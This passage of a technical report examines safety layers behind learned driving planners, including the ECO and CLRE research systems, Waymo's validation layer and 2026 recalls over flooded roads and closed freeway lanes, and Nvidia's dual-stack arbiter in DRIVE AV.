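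*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* tests a wrapper, ECO, that smooths the planner's trajectory without accounting for the road edge or other road users. ECO raised the simulated driving score of VaVAM, a planner whose plans often broke the car's motion limits, from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100. The gain was 36.2 points in easy scenarios but only 1.2 in hard ones and 2.7 in extreme ones, so smoothing does little for the rare scenarios that safety layers are meant to handle. In a second simulator, at-fault collisions fell from 18.0% to 15.2% of scenes, while the off-road rate rose slightly, from 28.0% to 29.7%.

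### Penalties first, then a hard check

CLRE, the system in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), optimises several starting plans, such as braking, following the planner or moving sideways. Penalties keep each plan away from road edges and other road users. A separate test then rejects every plan that comes within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position in the next three seconds, and the car follows the best-scoring plan that remains.

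| System | Motion limits | Road edge | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab2Car | Hard | Hard and soft boundaries | Hard and soft boundaries, limits on progress |
| FusionAssurance | Hard | Not considered | Penalty |
| ECO | Smoothness penalty | Not considered | Not considered |
| CLRE | Hard | Penalty | Penalty, then pass-or-fail check |

On 220 simulated routes, CLRE reduced the collisions of a learned planner called VAD from 117 to 97, although the car drove further. The collision rate fell from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. In a smaller test on 36 routes, the car had 10 collisions with the full system and 17 without the final check, over almost the same distance. With only the penalties in place, the car had followed plans that the check would have rejected.

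The system also rewards progress, and this reward was the largest term in 94% of the optimisations while the car was moving. Without the reward, collisions in the smaller test fell to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a scenario.

The check covers only the most likely prediction for each road user. When Hu and colleagues included every prediction with a probability of at least 10%, the share of cases in which no plan passed rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. When no plan passes, CLRE follows the centre of the route at the car's current speed, and a forward radar can slow or stop the car. This backup does not have to pass the collision check, and the radar covers only the area ahead, so a vehicle approaching from the side could still hit the car. Hu and colleagues say that their test is not a formal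 safety certificate.

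## Trajectory checks in commercial vehicles: Waymo and Nvidia

Waymo runs a safety layer behind the learned planner in its driverless robotaxis. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, far more than any research system. But Waymo has published few technical details of the layer, and most of what is public comes from two company blog posts.

### What Waymo has published

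The first post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, appeared in December 2025. It describes two networks that read the car's sensors. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other features. The slower one, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A third network, the World Decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. A separate "onboard validation layer" then verifies those trajectories.

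According to the second post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as "a hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent but also "AI-based", and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

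Both posts describe the check but not what the car does when a trajectory fails. The car might take another candidate, as SafetyNet does, follow an escape trajectory it verified earlier, as Pek and Althoff's BMW did, or just brake. The choice matters most on a freeway, where a car braking at 5 m/s² from 65 mph (29 m/s) needs 84 m to stop and is then stationary in a lane of moving traffic.

Neither post contains a proof or the assumptions that a proof would need, such as how much grip the road has or how other drivers may behave. The posts also omit the intervention rate, which Vitelli and colleagues reported for SafetyNet, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how often its layer intervenes.

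Waymo doesn't say which checks in its "AI-based" layer are formulas and which are learned, which makes the layer harder to judge. Some checks need no learning, such as comparing the sideways acceleration in a bend with a fixed limit. Others require judgement, such as deciding whether a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light. A learned check may handle such cases better than a fixed rule but, like a learned barrier function, it may fail in rare scenarios.

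### Two components that share their mistakes

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the network it checks. According to the December post, the World Decoder produces both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", so the layer seems to take some of its information from that network. If the network fails to recognise a row of cones, the planner may plan a path through them and the layer may not reject it.

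Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours and the check misses one in 100 of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in a million hours. But if half of the dangerous trajectories come from a perception error that the check shares, the check misses all of those, and one gets through about every 20,000 hours, which is about 50 times as often.

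Sharing also has a practical benefit, because a check needs the positions of objects and lanes, and Waymo's network outputs them in a form that other software can read. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands provides much less of this information. Waymo may also supply the layer with data from a second perception system, but the posts do not mention one.

### Nvidia's second planner

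Nvidia's DRIVE AV, the driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, includes both a check and a second complete set of driving software, or "stack". Nvidia says an end-to-end network does the core driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel, providing guardrails as well as redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

Unlike a robotaxi, the CLA needs a human to supervise it at all times and take over when necessary. NVIDIA markets its system as "Level 2++", and Level 2 means driver assistance. The driver is therefore a further safety layer, and a good record on the road would not show how well the other two work.

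The best available accounts of how the car chooses between the two stacks are second-hand. *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, by the software supplier Spyrosoft, explains that both stacks propose trajectories at the same time and an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one. Nvidia's Safety Force Field, a mathematically defined override, sets the outer limit on what the car may do. *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), from the technology site RoboHorizon, describes the choice similarly and cites Sarah Tariq, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that the chosen path is usually the network's.

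"Safer and more comfortable" is not a complete rule, because the two can conflict. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist. The classical stack brakes at 3 m/s² and leaves a gap of 1.5 m, while the network brakes at 1 m/s² and leaves 1.2 m. An arbiter might score each trajectory by its gap minus a weight $w$ times its braking:

$$1.5-3w\quad\text{against}\quad 1.2-w.$$

The arbiter chooses the network's trajectory whenever $w$ is above 0.15. With a large enough weight on comfort, it would choose the trajectory with the smaller gap, and only the outer bound would limit how small that gap could get. Nvidia's real arbiter may work differently, for instance by discarding every unsafe trajectory before it compares the rest on comfort. The word "usually" is also vague, since it could mean 60% of the time or 99.9%.

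In this design, the classical stack serves as the safe trajectory generator, which Waymo's posts leave out. It already has another trajectory ready when the network's is unacceptable. As with the two planners in Mosaic, the benefit depends on how often both stacks are wrong at the same time. RoboHorizon reports that the whole system runs on one chip and uses no lidar, so some failures could affect both stacks at once, although Nvidia says the car's overall design includes redundant hardware and several types of sensor.

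Nvidia is extending the approach to cars without a supervising driver. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes a Level 4 version of DRIVE AV, in which the car drives itself within set conditions. It again runs an end-to-end network and a classical stack side by side. For robotaxis, Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes "independent safety checks" alongside the Alpamayo driving model but doesn't explain the checks' decision rules. A wrong choice by the arbiter would matter much more in these cars because no human is there to correct it.

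### A car that saw the water and drove on

Waymo's 2026 recalls are rare evidence of how a commercial fleet with a validation layer can fail. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports, so the accounts below are mostly Waymo's own.

The first recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

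The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the defect because they ran the same generations of software. On faster roads, the software could slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The car had detected the water, so a failure of perception alone does not explain the defect. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), stopping takes 32 m with braking of 5 m/s², or 53 m if the wet road allows only 3 m/s². The report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, so we can't tell whether it could have stopped in time. Waymo also left the cause field blank.

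A safety layer can reject a trajectory into deep water only if its definition of failure includes deep water. This is harder to define than a collision or running a red light, because a car can drive through a shallow puddle but not through a flooded underpass. Sensors that measure the water's surface may also not reveal its depth. A layer that forbids all standing water would strand the car in heavy rain, while the reliability of a layer that estimates depth is limited by the accuracy of its estimates.

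On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes as an interim remedy to keep its fleet away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. In Hsu and colleagues' terms, it narrowed the operational design domain. Three weeks later, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy, and asked for a description of it. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

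### Closed ramps and closed lanes

The second recall concerned cars entering closed sections of real freeways, as in this report's closed-ramp example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 events. Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The table also includes later incidents from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

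| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs, Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Passed ramp closure signs, Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes, Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, or about 2.6 million between 11 April and 18 May. The 13 listed events therefore amount to a low average rate of about one per 200,000 trips, though the rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips stay on city streets. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. All the cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. The average rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a car that arrives at such a closure, or to the people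 working there.

Waymo says its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave "inappropriate" priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either cause could have affected the Bay Area cars. If the validation layer shares the planner's perception, it could miss the zone too. Misplaced priorities, however, could lead the software to enter a lane even after detecting that it is closed.

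This second cause resembles the trade-off in FusionAssurance, where the optimiser incurs one penalty to avoid a larger one, although Waymo does not say how its software represents priorities. Treating every closed lane as a hard constraint would prevent the trade-off but could be dangerous in an emergency. A coned-off lane, like the shoulder in Pek's simulation, may be the only way to avoid hitting a vehicle that stops suddenly, so the designer has to decide which hazards justify entering a closed lane.

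The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be inside one. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had instead sped up in a construction zone in May while police were nearby. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that has already entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

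### After the fix

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" to public safety, as The Straits Times reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department pointed out that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states.

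On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One is for closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and the cars stay off freeways until it is ready. The other is for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, traces this recall to a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

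School buses provide a more direct test of compliance with traffic law, because the rule is simply that cars must stop when the bus's red lights flash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over violations of this rule. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

These incidents show that a fleet with a validation layer can still drive where it should not, but they do not show that the layer failed, because neither recall report mentions it. The layer may have approved the trajectories because it lacked a rule or had the wrong information. It may also have rejected some of them but had no better alternative. Recall reports would not include any cases in which the layer stopped other cars from entering flooded roads or closed ramps.

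### Why crash statistics cannot isolate the layer

Waymo's main evidence for safety is its crash rate compared with that of human drivers. The December 2025 post claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures as 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries, which matches the tenfold claim. According to Rivers, by autumn 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, a twentyfold reduction.

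Such a figure depends on which human drivers Waymo compares itself with. Human crashes include ones involving drunk drivers or old cars, and ones on roads that Waymo doesn't serve. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable, which would require at least similar roads and conditions. The company also decides when to keep its cars off flooded roads or freeways, and the human figures should also exclude any hours it avoids for safety reasons.

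The Los Angeles Times compared Waymo with its own past rather than with human drivers. Its article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. If crashes triple while mileage quadruples, for example, the rate falls by a quarter.

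Neither comparison isolates the safety layer's effect from that of the rest of the system. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per unit of distance and Waymo's cars have 0.09. Waymo's rate could result from a planner that would have 0.1 crashes on its own and a layer that prevents 10% of them. It could also result from a planner that would have 1.8, almost twice the human rate, and a layer that prevents 95%, the reduction that SafetyNet achieved in simulation. Better sensors, detailed maps, remote assistance and restrictions on where the cars drive could also account for part of the difference from human drivers.

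Testing the layer requires comparing the same planner with and without it. Switching the layer off on public roads would be reckless, but Waymo could run the comparison in its simulator, as Vitelli and colleagues did for SafetyNet. It could also take every intervention from its driving records and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the rejected trajectory. These simulations would show how many crashes the layer prevents and how often it brakes unnecessarily, but they would not count the dangerous trajectories it approves.

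Crash statistics also miss most of the failures in the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November construction zones, so the statistics don't distinguish a car that drove past workers at speed from one that stayed on an open road.

### The dispute over single networks

Two of Waymo's rivals, Tesla and the British developer Wayve, think the industry should rely on one large network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says his team abandoned separate components, although they were easier to debug, because human values were so hard to write as code. Both companies expect simple designs to win as data and computing power grow, as has often happened elsewhere in AI.

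Elluswamy's objection applies to safety checks as much as to planners. Someone has to specify when water is too deep to enter, or when a driver may cross a line of cones to avoid something worse, and the recalls suggest that neither is easy. This difficulty adds to the case Pini and colleagues make against rule-based fallbacks.

Waymo replies that a single network can't meet its safety standard. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake by starting again. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Engineers can test each part of a modular system against its intended function, for example by comparing the detected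 objects with those actually present.

Axios points out that this argument also suits Waymo's business, because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Waymo's own figures cannot settle the question, because the company has not published a comparison of its system with a single network on the same roads.

"End-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov notes, and the system can still have several parts. Waymo trains its networks together in this way. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system," but Understanding AI could not establish how it works. A company can also train a planner end to end and put a separate check behind it, as Nvidia does.

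Deciding what the check should consist of is harder. Waymo objects to single networks partly because nobody can see how they reach a decision, but its own validation layer is AI-based, so the same objection applies to any learned network in that layer. Replacing those networks with fixed rules would make the layer easier to inspect but would bring back the problem that Elluswamy describes.
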